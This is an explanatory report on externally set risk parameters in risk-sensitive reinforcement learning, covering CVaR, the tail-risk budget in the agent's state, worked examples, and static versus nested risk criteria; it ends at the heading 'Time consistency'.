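# Externally Set and Randomised Risk Parameters in Reinforcement Learning Agents

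## Risk measures and the reinforcement learning setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The usual aim is the highest average total reward. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning gives bad outcomes more weight than they would have in an ordinary average. In many methods, a number chosen outside the agent, called the risk setting, determines how much more weight they get. The person or organisation that chooses this number for a deployed agent is the operator. Some training methods draw the number at random for each episode, so that the agent practises under many values before an operator chooses one.

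### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, then receives a reward (a single number) and observes a new state. The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions, or into probabilities of actions. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities that govern the next state and the reward. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the state contains all the information from the past that is relevant to future outcomes (*Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). This assumption may not hold for a risk-sensitive agent, because its best action may depend on how much reward it has already collected, and an ordinary state need not record that.

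An episode is one run from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Many papers discount later rewards by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes the return $G = \sum_t \gamma^t R_t$. The ordinary goal is to find the policy with the highest expected return (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). A state's value is the expected return from that state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following some policy, often the best one.

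Q-learning estimates the action values of the best policy from experience. After each step the agent nudges its old estimate towards a new one:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \beta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $\beta$ is a small step size, $r$ is the reward just received and $s'$ is the state that followed. The update uses the agent's own estimate for $s'$, so the agent can learn from single steps without waiting for the episode to end. Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2023) note in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* that the target in such updates is generally biased, since the agent's estimate may be wrong, but often has lower variance than a full observed return.

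Q-learning is also "off-policy". *Feature Reinforcement Learning In Practice* (2011) explains that the estimates approximate the values of the best policy whatever actions the agent takes, provided that it tries every action in every state often enough and the step sizes are suitable. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will generally not try the others often enough. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent acts at random with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

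### What an average leaves out

Suppose a steady policy earns a return of 8 in half of all episodes and 12 in the other half, while a risky policy for the same task earns 15 with probability 0.80, 0 with probability 0.15, and −40 with probability 0.05. Both have an expected return of 10 (for the risky policy, 12 + 0 − 2), so an agent that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either. If the risky policy's highest return rose from 15 to 15.1, the agent would choose that policy and accept a return of −40 in one episode out of twenty.

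Wang and Chapman (2021), in *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, consider this a key limitation of the risk-neutral approach. They contrast it with the opposite practice in safety engineering of planning for the worst disturbance that could occur. Worst-case planning has worked well in aerospace, but it needs reliable bounds on what can go wrong and can produce policies too cautious to use. Risk-averse methods fall between these two approaches, and most of those relevant here use two risk measures from finance.

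Let the risk level $q$ be the share of worst outcomes under consideration. Value at risk, $\mathrm{VaR}_q$, is the $q$-quantile of the return, the smallest value $x$ for which the probability of a return of $x$ or less is at least $q$. Conditional value at risk, $\mathrm{CVaR}_q$, is the average return over the worst share $q$ of outcomes. *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) distinguishes the two by the question each is used to answer. In terms of returns, VaR is the best result among the worst share $q$ of cases, and CVaR is the expected result in those cases.

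For the risky policy at $q = 0.10$, start from the bottom. The return of −40 accounts for a probability of 0.05, which is not yet 0.10. Adding the return of 0 brings the total to 0.20, which is more than enough, so $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.10} = 0$. CVaR averages over the worst 10% exactly, and that means all of the −40 and only a third of the probability attached to 0:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.10} = \frac{0.05 \times (-40) + 0.05 \times 0}{0.10} = -20$$

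At $q = 0.25$ the tail takes in all of the −40, all of the 0 and a further 0.05 from the 15, so $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.25} = 15$ and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25} = \frac{0.05 \times (-40) + 0.15 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 15}{0.25} = -5$$

The splitting step is easy to get wrong. The tempting shortcut at $q = 0.10$ is to average every outcome at or below the VaR, which gives −2/0.20 = −10 and understates the danger by half. Oliveira (2026), in *Tail Risk Optimization with Discrete Distributions*, works through the same trap with losses of 0, 10 and 50 at the same three probabilities: the shortcut gives an average loss of 20, and the exact CVaR is 30. For discrete returns the safe definition is the one that Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, adopt, which in terms of $q$ reads

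$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \frac{1}{q}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[G\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \mathrm{VaR}_q\}\big] + \mathrm{VaR}_q\,\big(q - P[G \le \mathrm{VaR}_q]\big)\Big)$$

The second term corrects for the surplus probability at the VaR. CVaR also equals the average of all the quantiles below level $q$, and a variational formula gives it by optimising over thresholds on the return.

| Risk level $q$ | CVaR, steady policy | CVaR, risky policy |
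|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.50 | 8 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 8 | −5 |
| 0.10 | 8 | −20 |
| 0.05 | 8 | −40 |
| 0.01 | 8 | −40 |

At $q = 1$ the tail is the whole distribution, so CVaR is the mean, which is the same for both policies. As $q$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. For every $q$ between 0 and 1, the steady policy has the higher CVaR.

Two properties make CVaR the better basis for a dial. It registers how bad the disaster is: change the −40 to −400 and $\mathrm{VaR}_{0.10}$ is still 0, while $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.10}$ drops to −200. It also moves smoothly. Acerbi and Tasche prove that CVaR is continuous in the level for any distribution, whereas the risky policy's VaR leaps from 0 to 15 as $q$ passes 0.20. An operator who adjusts $q$ slightly therefore gets a slightly different score for each policy. (The agent may still switch abruptly from one policy to another, of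 course, if two scores cross.)

The literature has no standard notation. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, write $\alpha$ where this report uses $q$. *Adaptive Finite-Budget Training for CVaR Risk-Aware Q-Learning* (2026) works with losses and reverses the scale, so its $\alpha = 0.95$ corresponds to $q = 0.05$, and a larger $\alpha$ means more caution.

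### Estimating the whole distribution

An agent that stores only the mean return for each action cannot compute these risk measures. Distributional reinforcement learning replaces the mean with an estimate of the full distribution of the return. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) presents the version most relevant here. For each state and action, the agent keeps a fixed number $m$ of estimates and trains each to approximate a different quantile of the return.

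The update is surprisingly simple. Rowland and colleagues set it out for an estimate $\theta$ of the quantile at level $\tau$. The agent forms a sample return by adding the reward to a discounted draw $\theta'$ from its quantile estimates for the next state, and then applies

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \beta\,\big(\tau - \mathbf{1}\{r + \gamma\theta' < \theta\}\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.1$, the estimate rises by $0.1\beta$ when the sample lands at or above it and falls by $0.9\beta$ when the sample lands below. The distance between the sample and the estimate does not affect the update. The rises and falls cancel on average when one sample in ten lands below the estimate, which makes it the 0.1-quantile. Rowland and colleagues proved that, for a fixed policy, estimates of this kind converge with probability 1 to an approximation of the true quantiles, though this approximation is not always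 unique.

Suppose $m = 20$, with levels 0.025, 0.075, and so on up to 0.975. Perfect estimates for the risky policy would be −40 once, 0 three times and 15 sixteen times. Their average is 10, the ordinary action value, and *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2019) computes action values this way. The average of the lowest two is −20 and the average of the lowest five is −5, the same CVaRs as before. With $m = 5$, the lowest level is 0.1 and the estimates are 0, 15, 15, 15 and 15. Their average is 12, and none of them reflects the −40 return. A small $q$ is therefore not very informative unless the agent has enough low quantiles to represent the tail.

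Learning the distribution of returns does not by itself make an agent cautious. Luo and Delage class the standard quantile method as risk-neutral because it picks actions by the average over the whole distribution. Dabney and colleagues used the method to improve performance, and their agent significantly outperformed many recent methods on Atari 2600 games. An agent becomes cautious only when it ranks actions by something other than the mean. If it uses CVaR, it also matters whether CVaR is applied once to the return of the whole episode (static CVaR, the sense used so far) or again at every step (nested CVaR).

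### Randomness and ignorance

Such an agent estimates a distribution that describes randomness in the world and in its own choices. Rowland and colleagues list the sources of this randomness as action selection, state transitions and rewards. However long the agent trains, the risky policy will still end at −40 in one episode out of twenty.

The agent also does not know the true probabilities and, as *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, must infer the return distribution from finite data. After 20 episodes with the risky policy, there is a 36% chance that the agent has never seen the −40 outcome ($0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$). Its estimate of $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.10}$ would then be 0 or higher, although the true value is −20. After 100 episodes, the chance of never having seen that outcome is below 1%. More experience reduces the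 agent's ignorance, often called epistemic uncertainty, but not the randomness of the outcomes, often called aleatoric uncertainty.

A risk level acts on the randomness the agent has estimated, but it also gives some protection against errors in that estimate. Wang and Chapman point out that risk measures of CVaR's class equal the worst expected value over a family of alternative distributions. For CVaR, the family contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than $1/q$ times as likely as the agent believes. At $q = 0.10$, the worst such distribution for the risky policy gives −40 and 0 a probability of 0.5 each, and its mean is again −20. An agent that has underestimated the chance of a known disaster by a factor of up to ten is therefore still protected, in a sense. But a disaster missing from the agent's estimates has zero probability in every distribution in the family, whatever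 the value of $q$.

### Three numbers that go by the name of risk parameter

The **risk level** $q$ is a share and has no units, so it means the same thing in a game scored in millions as in a task scored in single points. A smaller $q$ is always stricter.

A **threshold on the return** is in units of reward. The agent tries to keep its expected shortfall small, where an episode's shortfall is the amount by which its return falls below the threshold, or zero if it does not. A threshold fixed at the start of an episode is a tail-risk budget. Papers on CVaR often use both a level and a threshold, which is how the two get confused. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2023) fixes a "risk tolerance" $\tau$, which is the level $q$, and adds a separate budget variable to the state. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* (2023) describes its version of that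 variable as what remains of the initial budget. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses $\alpha$ for the level and $b$ for the threshold, from which the agent subtracts each reward as it arrives.

Keeping this extra record can take a lot of computation. Wang and Chapman report that optimising CVaR for a simulated stormwater system took 136 hours on 30 processor cores, compared with 10 minutes for exponential utility. Exponential utility is a risk measure that needs no record beyond the current state. They add that their code was not built for efficiency.

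Raising the threshold also doesn't consistently make the agent more or less cautious. At a threshold of 0, the steady policy has no shortfall and the risky one has an expected shortfall of 2, so the agent chooses the steady policy. At −50, neither policy ever falls short, so the agent is indifferent. At 20, both always fall short, by 10 on average, and the agent is again comparing means.

A **limit on accumulated cost** applies to a cost that the designer defines separately from the reward, such as collisions or water spilled. The agent maximises reward while keeping that cost within bounds. The general control problem in Wang and Chapman has this form, with a reservoir whose water level must stay between zero and the height at which it overflows. Because the cost is separate, a poor return does not in itself break the limit, and an agent may exceed the limit badly while earning an excellent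 return. The protection also depends on which summary of the cost is limited. A cap of 1 on the expected cost per episode still permits a cost of 20 in one episode out of twenty, if the other nineteen have zero cost.

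## Adding a tail-risk budget to the agent's state

An ordinary agent can evaluate an action by adding its immediate reward to the value of the next state. CVaR cannot be broken down this way, because whether a return of 4 belongs to the worst fifth of outcomes depends on the returns of all the other episodes, which the agent cannot observe during a single episode. The standard remedy is to use each episode's shortfall below a fixed tail-risk budget $\eta$.

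### From a tail average to a threshold

The formula behind this comes from finance. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived it for portfolios of financial instruments and wrote it in terms of losses. In terms of returns it reads

$$q\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(G) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\,q\,\eta - \mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G)^+\big]\Big\}$$

where $(x)^+$ is $x$ if $x$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term is the expected shortfall below $\eta$. (In finance "expected shortfall" is also a name for CVaR itself. Here it always means the average shortfall below a stated threshold.)

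To see why the formula holds, call the expression in braces the score of $\eta$, and raise $\eta$ by a tiny amount $\delta$. The first term grows by $q\delta$. Every episode that ends at or below $\eta$ now falls short by $\delta$ more, so the expected shortfall grows by $\delta$ times the probability of such an episode. The net change in the score is

$$\delta\,\big(q - P[G \le \eta]\big)$$

Raising $\eta$ therefore pays as long as less than a share $q$ of episodes end at or below it, and stops paying once the share reaches $q$. That first happens at $\mathrm{VaR}_q$, which is therefore a maximiser. Putting it into the score gives

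$$q\,\mathrm{VaR}_q - \mathbb{E}\big[(\mathrm{VaR}_q - G)^+\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[G\,\mathbf{1}\{G \le \mathrm{VaR}_q\}\big] + \mathrm{VaR}_q\big(q - P[G \le \mathrm{VaR}_q]\big)$$

and the right-hand side is $q$ times the exact definition of CVaR that Acerbi and Tasche adopt.

The risky policy from before has returns of −40, 0 and 15 with probabilities 0.05, 0.15 and 0.80. With $q = 0.10$ and $\eta = -40$, no episode falls short and the score is −4. Between −40 and 0, the score rises by 0.05 for every point added to $\eta$, because only 5% of episodes fall short, and it reaches −2 at $\eta = 0$. Between 0 and 15, 20% of episodes fall short and the score drops by 0.10 per point, to −3.5 at $\eta = 15$. The maximum is −2, and dividing it by $q$ gives a CVaR of −20, as before.

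VaR need not be the only maximiser. At $q = 0.20$, exactly 20% of the risky policy's episodes end at or below any threshold from 0 up to 15, so the score is constant over that range. Rockafellar and Uryasev's proof assumed continuous distributions, in which no single outcome has positive probability. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) later covered discrete distributions such as this one.

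The formula has the practical advantage of not requiring the VaR in advance. The search over $\eta$ produces it as a by-product, and an average over sampled outcomes can approximate the expectation.

### Budget first, policy second

With a choice of policies the problem becomes a double maximisation, over the policy $\pi$ and over $\eta$. The order of two maximisations makes no difference to the result, so $\eta$ can go on the outside:

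$$\max_{\pi}\; q\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q(G^\pi) = \max_{\eta}\Big\{\,q\,\eta - \min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G^\pi)^+\big]\Big\}$$

The inner problem is to find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall for a given $\eta$. The outer problem is a one-dimensional search for the best $\eta$.

The inner problem is much easier than the original one, because for a fixed $\eta$ the objective is an ordinary expectation. Each episode has a definite shortfall at its end, whatever happens in other episodes. The only difficulty left is that an ordinary state need not record past rewards, so the agent carries a second number alongside it, the residual budget $y$. It starts at $y_1 = \eta$, and after each reward

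$$y_{t+1} = y_t - r_t$$

After the last reward, $y$ equals $\eta - G$. A positive final value is the shortfall, and a final value of zero or less means the return reached the threshold.

Discounting changes the update. Writing the first reward separately gives

$$\eta - \big(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big) = \gamma\Big[\frac{\eta - r_0}{\gamma} - \big(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots\big)\Big]$$

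The bracket on the right has the same form as the left-hand side, one step later, with $(\eta - r_0)/\gamma$ in place of $\eta$. The update is therefore $y' = (y - r)/\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a budget of 20 and a first reward of 2, the residual budget is $18/0.9 = 20$. The agent has earned 2 of its 20 points, but later rewards are discounted, so it still needs a return of 20 from the next step onward to make up the remaining 18. If the first reward is 0, the residual budget rises to about 22.2.

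### Why the agent needs no other memory

*Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk criteria* (Bäuerle and Ott, 2011) studies CVaR under its other name, average-value-at-risk. It proves that, for any given $\eta$, if an optimal policy exists, there is one that uses only the current state and the residual budget, together with the time step if the episode has a fixed length. The policy can ignore the rest of the episode's history of states, actions and rewards.

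Bäuerle and Ott first show, by induction on the number of steps left, that the pair (state, residual budget) behaves as the state of an ordinary MDP whose only cost is a final one equal to the shortfall. They then use the standard result that, in an ordinary MDP, a policy that uses the full history can do no better than the best policy that uses only the current state. Because the history of the enlarged process contains the history of the original one, this covers every history-dependent policy in the original problem. They also give conditions under which an optimal policy exists, chiefly bounded costs, compact sets of available actions and a form of continuity. *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR* gives a separate proof from first principles for problems with rewards and fixed-length episodes.

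Bäuerle and Ott call the residual budget a sufficient statistic of the history. If two episodes reach the same state at the same time with the same $y$, the agent should take the same action in both, however different the episodes were before then. Kim and Min (2026) point out in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning* that someone must also supply the starting value $\eta$, and that the same rule started from a different $\eta$ is a different policy.

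The enlarged MDP can be solved backwards from the end. Let $W_t(s,y)$ be the smallest expected shortfall that any policy can achieve from state $s$ at time $t$ with residual budget $y$. After the last of $T$ steps there is nothing left to decide, so

$$W_{T+1}(s,y) = (y)^+$$

and for every earlier step

$$W_t(s,y) = \min_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,W_{t+1}(s',\, y - r)\,\big]$$

where the expectation is over the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ that follow action $a$. The best action for each pair $(s,y)$ is the one that attains the minimum. The outer search then uses only the first step's values:

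$$q\,\mathrm{CVaR}^*_q = \max_\eta\big\{\,q\,\eta - W_1(s_1,\eta)\big\}$$

where $\mathrm{CVaR}^*_q$ is the highest CVaR any policy can reach. This calculation needs the true probabilities. An agent without them has to estimate the same values from sampled episodes.

With discounting, the recursion becomes $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[W(s',(y-r)/\gamma)]$, minimised over actions. Bäuerle and Ott extend it to episodes that never end. They show that each application of the recursion multiplies the error in a trial set of values by at most $\gamma$, so repeated application converges on a single answer. The optimal rule then depends only on $s$ and $y$, not on the time step.

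As with the steady and risky policies, an agent that cannot reach its threshold compares policies only by their mean return. With a residual budget, this can happen partway through an episode. If the episode goes badly enough, the agent is risk-neutral from then on, even if its operator chose a very small $q$.

### A two-step example

Suppose the first reward is 0 or 10 with equal chance, and the agent cannot influence it. The agent then chooses between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2. The gamble has the higher mean, 7.6.

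Start with the second step. With residual budget $y$, the expected shortfalls are

$$\text{sure 4: } (y-4)^+ \qquad\quad \text{gamble: } 0.8\,(y-12)^+ + 0.2\,(y+10)^+$$

Up to $y = 4$ the sure reward has no shortfall at all, so the gamble cannot be better. Between 4 and 12 the comparison is between $y - 4$ and $0.2y + 2$, which are equal at $y = 7.5$. Above 12 the gamble's shortfall is $y - 7.6$, which is 3.6 less than that of the sure reward, the difference between the two means. So the gamble has the smaller expected shortfall exactly when $y$ exceeds 7.5, and

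$$W_2(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & y \le 4\\ y-4 & 4 \le y \le 7.5\\ 0.2y+2 & 7.5 \le y \le 12\\ y-7.6 & y \ge 12\end{cases}$$

If the agent starts with a budget of $\eta$, its residual budget at the second step is $\eta$ after a reward of 0 and $\eta - 10$ after a reward of 10, so $W_1(\eta) = 0.5\,W_2(\eta) + 0.5\,W_2(\eta - 10)$. Three starting budgets give three different policies.

| $\eta$ | $y$ after 0 | Choice | $y$ after 10 | Choice | Expected shortfall $W_1(\eta)$ |
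|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | sure 4 | −6 | sure 4 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | gamble | 2 | sure 4 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 20 | gamble | 10 | gamble | 8.2 |

The risk level $q$ enters only in the outer step, which picks the budget $\eta$ with the highest score $q\eta - W_1(\eta)$. At $q = 0.2$ the three budgets score 0.8, 0.2 and −4.2, so the best budget is $\eta = 4$ and the CVaR is $0.8/0.2 = 4$. At $q = 0.5$ they score 2, 3.8 and 1.8, so the best budget is $\eta = 12$ and the CVaR is $3.8/0.5 = 7.6$.

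A search over all values of $\eta$ confirms both answers. $W_1$ consists of straight segments, and the score can only peak at 4, 12, 14 or 22, where the slope of $W_1$ increases. Hence

$$q\,\mathrm{CVaR}^*_q = \max\{\,4q,\;\; 12q - 2.2,\;\; 14q - 3.2,\;\; 22q - 9.4\,\}$$

The first two expressions are equal at $q = 0.275$, the middle two at $q = 0.5$ and the last two at $q = 0.775$. Budgets of 12 and 14 lead to the same choices, so the policy changes only twice. The agent should always take the sure 4 when $q$ is below 0.275, gamble only after a bad first reward when $q$ is between 0.275 and 0.775, and always gamble when $q$ is above 0.775.

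The CVaRs of the four possible fixed policies, computed directly from their returns, agree.

| Policy | $q = 0.2$ | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.9$ | $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | **4** | 4 | 8.44 | 9 |
| Gamble after 0 only | 1 | **7.6** | 10.44 | 10.8 |
| Gamble after 10 only | 2 | 3.2 | 9.56 | 10.8 |
| Always gamble | −5 | 5.2 | **11.56** | **12.6** |

Gambling only after a first reward of 10 is never the best policy here, although a cautious agent might be expected to wait for that cushion. This policy has the same mean return as gambling only after a first reward of 0, but at $q = 0.5$ its CVaR is less than half as high. After a first reward of 10, the sure 4 brings the return to 14, which is above the worst half of returns, and gambling would put that at risk. After a first reward of 0, the sure 4 leaves the return at 4, which is certain to be in the worst half, while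 the gamble raises it to 12 four times out of five.

Adding $y$ to the state raises the agent's CVaR at $q = 0.5$ to 7.6. If the agent could not tell at the second step which first reward it had received, its CVaR would be at most 5.2, even if it could choose at random between the two options.

### A larger budget makes a bolder agent

The residual budget $y$ runs down as things go right, although the word "budget" suggests an allowance that runs down as things go wrong. It is closer to a target that the agent has yet to earn, so a large $y$ late in the episode means that the agent is far behind. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* describes an initial budget that the agent must manage carefully, which could easily lead a reader to think that using it up is bad.

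Raising a threshold on the return can also make the agent gamble more, although an operator may well see a higher threshold as a stricter demand and expect a more careful agent. In the example, raising it from 4 to 20 takes the agent from never gambling to always gambling. At 4, only disasters count as shortfalls, and the agent avoids them. At 20, most outcomes fall short, and a sure 4 falls short by 16, so the agent gambles to reduce the average shortfall.

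The same pattern holds whenever an agent chooses between a sure final reward and an uncertain one. As long as $y$ is below the sure reward, taking that reward leaves no shortfall, so no option can do better. Above that level, each unit increase in $y$ adds one unit to the sure reward's shortfall and at most one unit to the uncertain option's. So once the two shortfalls are equal in this range, the uncertain option's shortfall is never the larger one at any higher $y$. Low rewards early in the episode leave $y$ high and therefore favour the uncertain option. Kim and Min describe the opposite policy as optimal for a small decision tree, with the agent taking the sure reward when the rewards so far are low, but the inequalities in that passage appear to be reversed.

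The link with $q$ is just as firm for the budgets that the outer search selects. Raising $q$ by a small amount adds that amount times $\eta$ to each budget's score, so larger budgets gain more, and a budget that already beats every smaller one will still do so. As $q$ rises towards risk-neutrality, the best $\eta$ can therefore stay the same or rise, but cannot fall (apart from ties). An operator who picks $\eta$ directly has less guidance, because a very low budget leaves the agent indifferent, as the threshold of −50 did earlier.

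Bäuerle and Ott give the example of a gambler who starts with a capital of 5 and plays five games, each with a 0.8 chance of winning, choosing how much to stake before each game. They computed optimal policies for twelve risk levels and simulated each policy 100,000 times. At $q = 0.025$ the gambler never bets and ends with 5. At $q = 0.877$ the optimal policy is to stake everything on every game, which ends in either 160 or ruin. The probability of ruin is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. Between these levels, the spread of outcomes narrows and ruin becomes less likely as $q$ falls. As risk aversion increases, their threshold on cost rises, so the equivalent threshold on returns falls.

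A small change in the risk level can change the agent's behaviour a great deal or not at all. At a level of 0.877, which leaves out the best 12% of outcomes, the gambler still uses the all-or-nothing strategy that maximises expected capital. At $q = 0.7155$, that strategy has an estimated CVaR of 9.13, compared with 16.72 for the policy that is optimal at that level, whose final capital never exceeded about 30 in the simulations.

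### One table for every risk level

The recursion for $W$ does not contain $q$, so once the table of values covers all relevant pairs of state and residual budget, repeating the outer search is enough to find the best policy for any risk level. In the two-step example, $W_1$ gave the answers for $q = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, and a line of arithmetic with it would give the answer for $q = 0.35$. The drawback is a larger table, with an extra dimension and entries for every residual budget that the agent might reach.

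The outer search can stop at a peak that is not the highest. For one fixed policy, the score has a single peak or a single flat top as $\eta$ varies. But the best policy changes with $\eta$, and the search uses the highest score any policy achieves at each $\eta$, which can have several peaks. At $q = 0.3$ in the example, the score is 1.2 at $\eta = 4$, drops to 0.5 at 7.5 and rises to 1.4 at 12. A search that climbed from below and stopped at the first peak would return a CVaR of 4 when 4.67 was available. Rockafellar and Uryasev's portfolio problems avoid this because the loss is a convex function of the holdings, which rules out false peaks. Bäuerle and Ott note that sequential problems are in general not convex.

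A plain grid search is safe enough if the table is accurate. Lowering $\eta$ by 0.1 from its best value cannot increase the expected shortfall, so it reduces the score by at most $0.1q$ and the CVaR by at most 0.1. A grid with spacing 0.1 therefore comes within 0.1 of the best CVaR, however small $q$ is.

Bäuerle and Ott also suggest skipping the outer search. A decision maker could express an attitude to risk by fixing the threshold instead of the risk level, then minimising the expected shortfall below it. Under some assumptions the resulting policy is also CVaR-optimal for some risk level, though the decision maker does not know in advance which. This may suit an operator who already has a natural threshold, such as the income needed to cover fixed costs. However, the threshold can be a coarse setting. In the example, every $\eta$ between 7.5 and 17.5 produces the same policy, and a value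 just outside that range produces a different one.

### CVaR as a limit

In the problems so far, the agent maximises CVaR. An operator may prefer to let the agent pursue good average performance and use CVaR only to rule out policies whose tail is too bad. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) studies this version. The agent minimises one expected cost while keeping the CVaR of a second, separately defined cost $J$ at or below a limit $L$. Since high costs are bad, this CVaR is the average of $J$ over the share $q$ of episodes in which $J$ is highest.

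They apply the same variational formula to the limit and attach a price $\lambda$ to breaking it. The agent then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda\Big(\nu + \tfrac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(J - \nu)^+\big] - L\Big)$$

over both the policy and the threshold $\nu$, while the algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the limit is exceeded and lowers it if there is room to spare. The state again gains an extra number. It starts at $\nu$, and after each step the agent subtracts the second cost and divides by the discount factor. If the number is negative at the end, the agent pays a penalty of $\lambda/q$ for every point below zero.

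Here "budget" has its ordinary meaning, since incurring cost uses it up, but it starts at $\nu$ rather than at the operator's limit $L$. At the solution, $\nu$ is the VaR of the second cost, which never exceeds its CVaR and so never exceeds $L$. The extra number is therefore generally not the amount that remains of the limit.

The operator now sets two numbers, $q$ and $L$. Raising $L$ permits more risk, and lowering $q$ with $L$ unchanged permits less. A single table no longer works for every setting, because the penalty at the end contains both $\lambda$ and $q$, and a new limit will usually require a new $\lambda$. The guarantee is also weaker. Chow and colleagues prove that their algorithms converge to a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change improves. Their proof assumes that some policy can meet the limit with room to spare, so it does not cover limits that no policy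 can meet.

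## How a risk level applies over successive decisions

For a single decision, $q = 0.5$ unambiguously means that the agent ranks its options by the average of the worst half of each option's outcomes. When an episode contains two or more decisions, it can mean at least three things, and agents that use different interpretations can act differently in the same situation.

Static CVaR, the reading behind the tail-risk budget, applies $q$ once, to the return of the whole episode. A nested agent works backwards from the end. It takes the CVaR of the last reward, treats the answer as a certain payment, adds the reward before it, and takes the CVaR again:

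$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q\big[r_0 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[\,r_1 + \gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_q[\,r_2 + \dots]]\big]$$

In fixed-level choice, the agent ignores the rewards it has already received and, at each step, takes the action with the highest CVaR at level $q$, computed over the full distribution of the return still to come. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, call the three readings precommitted, nested and fixed CVaR.

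### One setting, different choices

In the two-step example, the choice after a first reward of 0 or 10 is between a sure 4 and a gamble that pays 12 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes contains all of the −10 and a probability of 0.3 from the 12, so

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.5} = \frac{0.2 \times (-10) + 0.3 \times 12}{0.5} = 3.2$$

That is less than 4, so at $q = 0.5$ a fixed-level agent takes the sure 4 whatever the first reward was, as does a nested agent that solves the problem backwards. Their returns are 4 or 14, which gives a static CVaR of 4. The static agent gambles only after a 0 and reaches 7.6.

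| Policy | Static CVaR, $q = 0.5$ | Nested CVaR, $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Gamble after 0 only | **7.6** | 3.2 |
| Gamble after 10 only | 3.2 | **4** |
| Always gamble | 5.2 | 3.2 |

Fixed-level choice has no column because it scores single actions, not whole policies. The nested score of 3.2 in the second row comes from taking a worst half twice. The agent first reduces the gamble to its worst half, then keeps only the worse half of the first step, which is the branch containing the gamble. Together these steps keep the worst quarter of outcomes, and 3.2 is also this policy's static CVaR at $q = 0.25$.

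### Bolder after losses

Under the static agent's policy, the worst half of all episodes is exactly the half that began with a 0. All of those episodes count, so the agent's implied risk level after a 0 is 1, and it takes the gamble for its higher mean. After a 10, an episode can end up in the tail only if the agent takes the gamble. The implied level is then 0, at which only the worst outcome matters, so the agent chooses the option whose worst outcome is 4 over the gamble, whose worst outcome is −10.

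In general, the implied level after an event is the share of subsequent episodes that fall in the worst fraction $q$ of all episodes. The probability-weighted average of these levels is always $q$ (here, half of 1 plus half of 0). A static agent that is more cautious than its setting in one branch must therefore be bolder in another.

Gagne and Dayan compare the static, fixed-level and nested agents on a small grid. The agent starts in the top left corner. Leaving on the right earns 3, leaving on the left costs 2, and falling off the bottom into lava costs 15. Any move can slip downwards, and moves to the right slip twice as often. At $q = 0.18$, the static agent heads right from every square, even in the bottom row beside the lava, although an operator may well expect an agent with a cautious setting to take extra care when things go badly. If it had *started* in the bottom row with the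 same setting, it would leave on the left. The fixed-level agent also sets out to the right, but turns back if slips have carried it down a row or two. The nested agent leaves on the left immediately. At much higher or lower levels, the three behave more alike.

Moghimi and Ku (2026), in *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures*, describe the converse of this pattern, in which a static agent becomes more cautious after favourable outcomes, and concede that this may seem unintuitive. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, call it an inverted "house money" effect, because people who have just won are supposed to gamble more freely. In their simulation, the static agent passes close to the lava early on and, having survived, keeps further away from it later.

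A static agent that is far behind is at most risk-neutral, so it never accepts a gamble with a lower average for the sake of its upside. Smaller gains make the agent more careful, but after a very large gain the return may no longer be able to fall in the tail. If the good first reward were 30, even a lost gamble would leave the return at 20, well above the threshold of 12, and the agent would be indifferent between its options. This is probably the charitable way to read the remark in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) that an agent can take more risk once it has collected enough reward.

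### Time consistency

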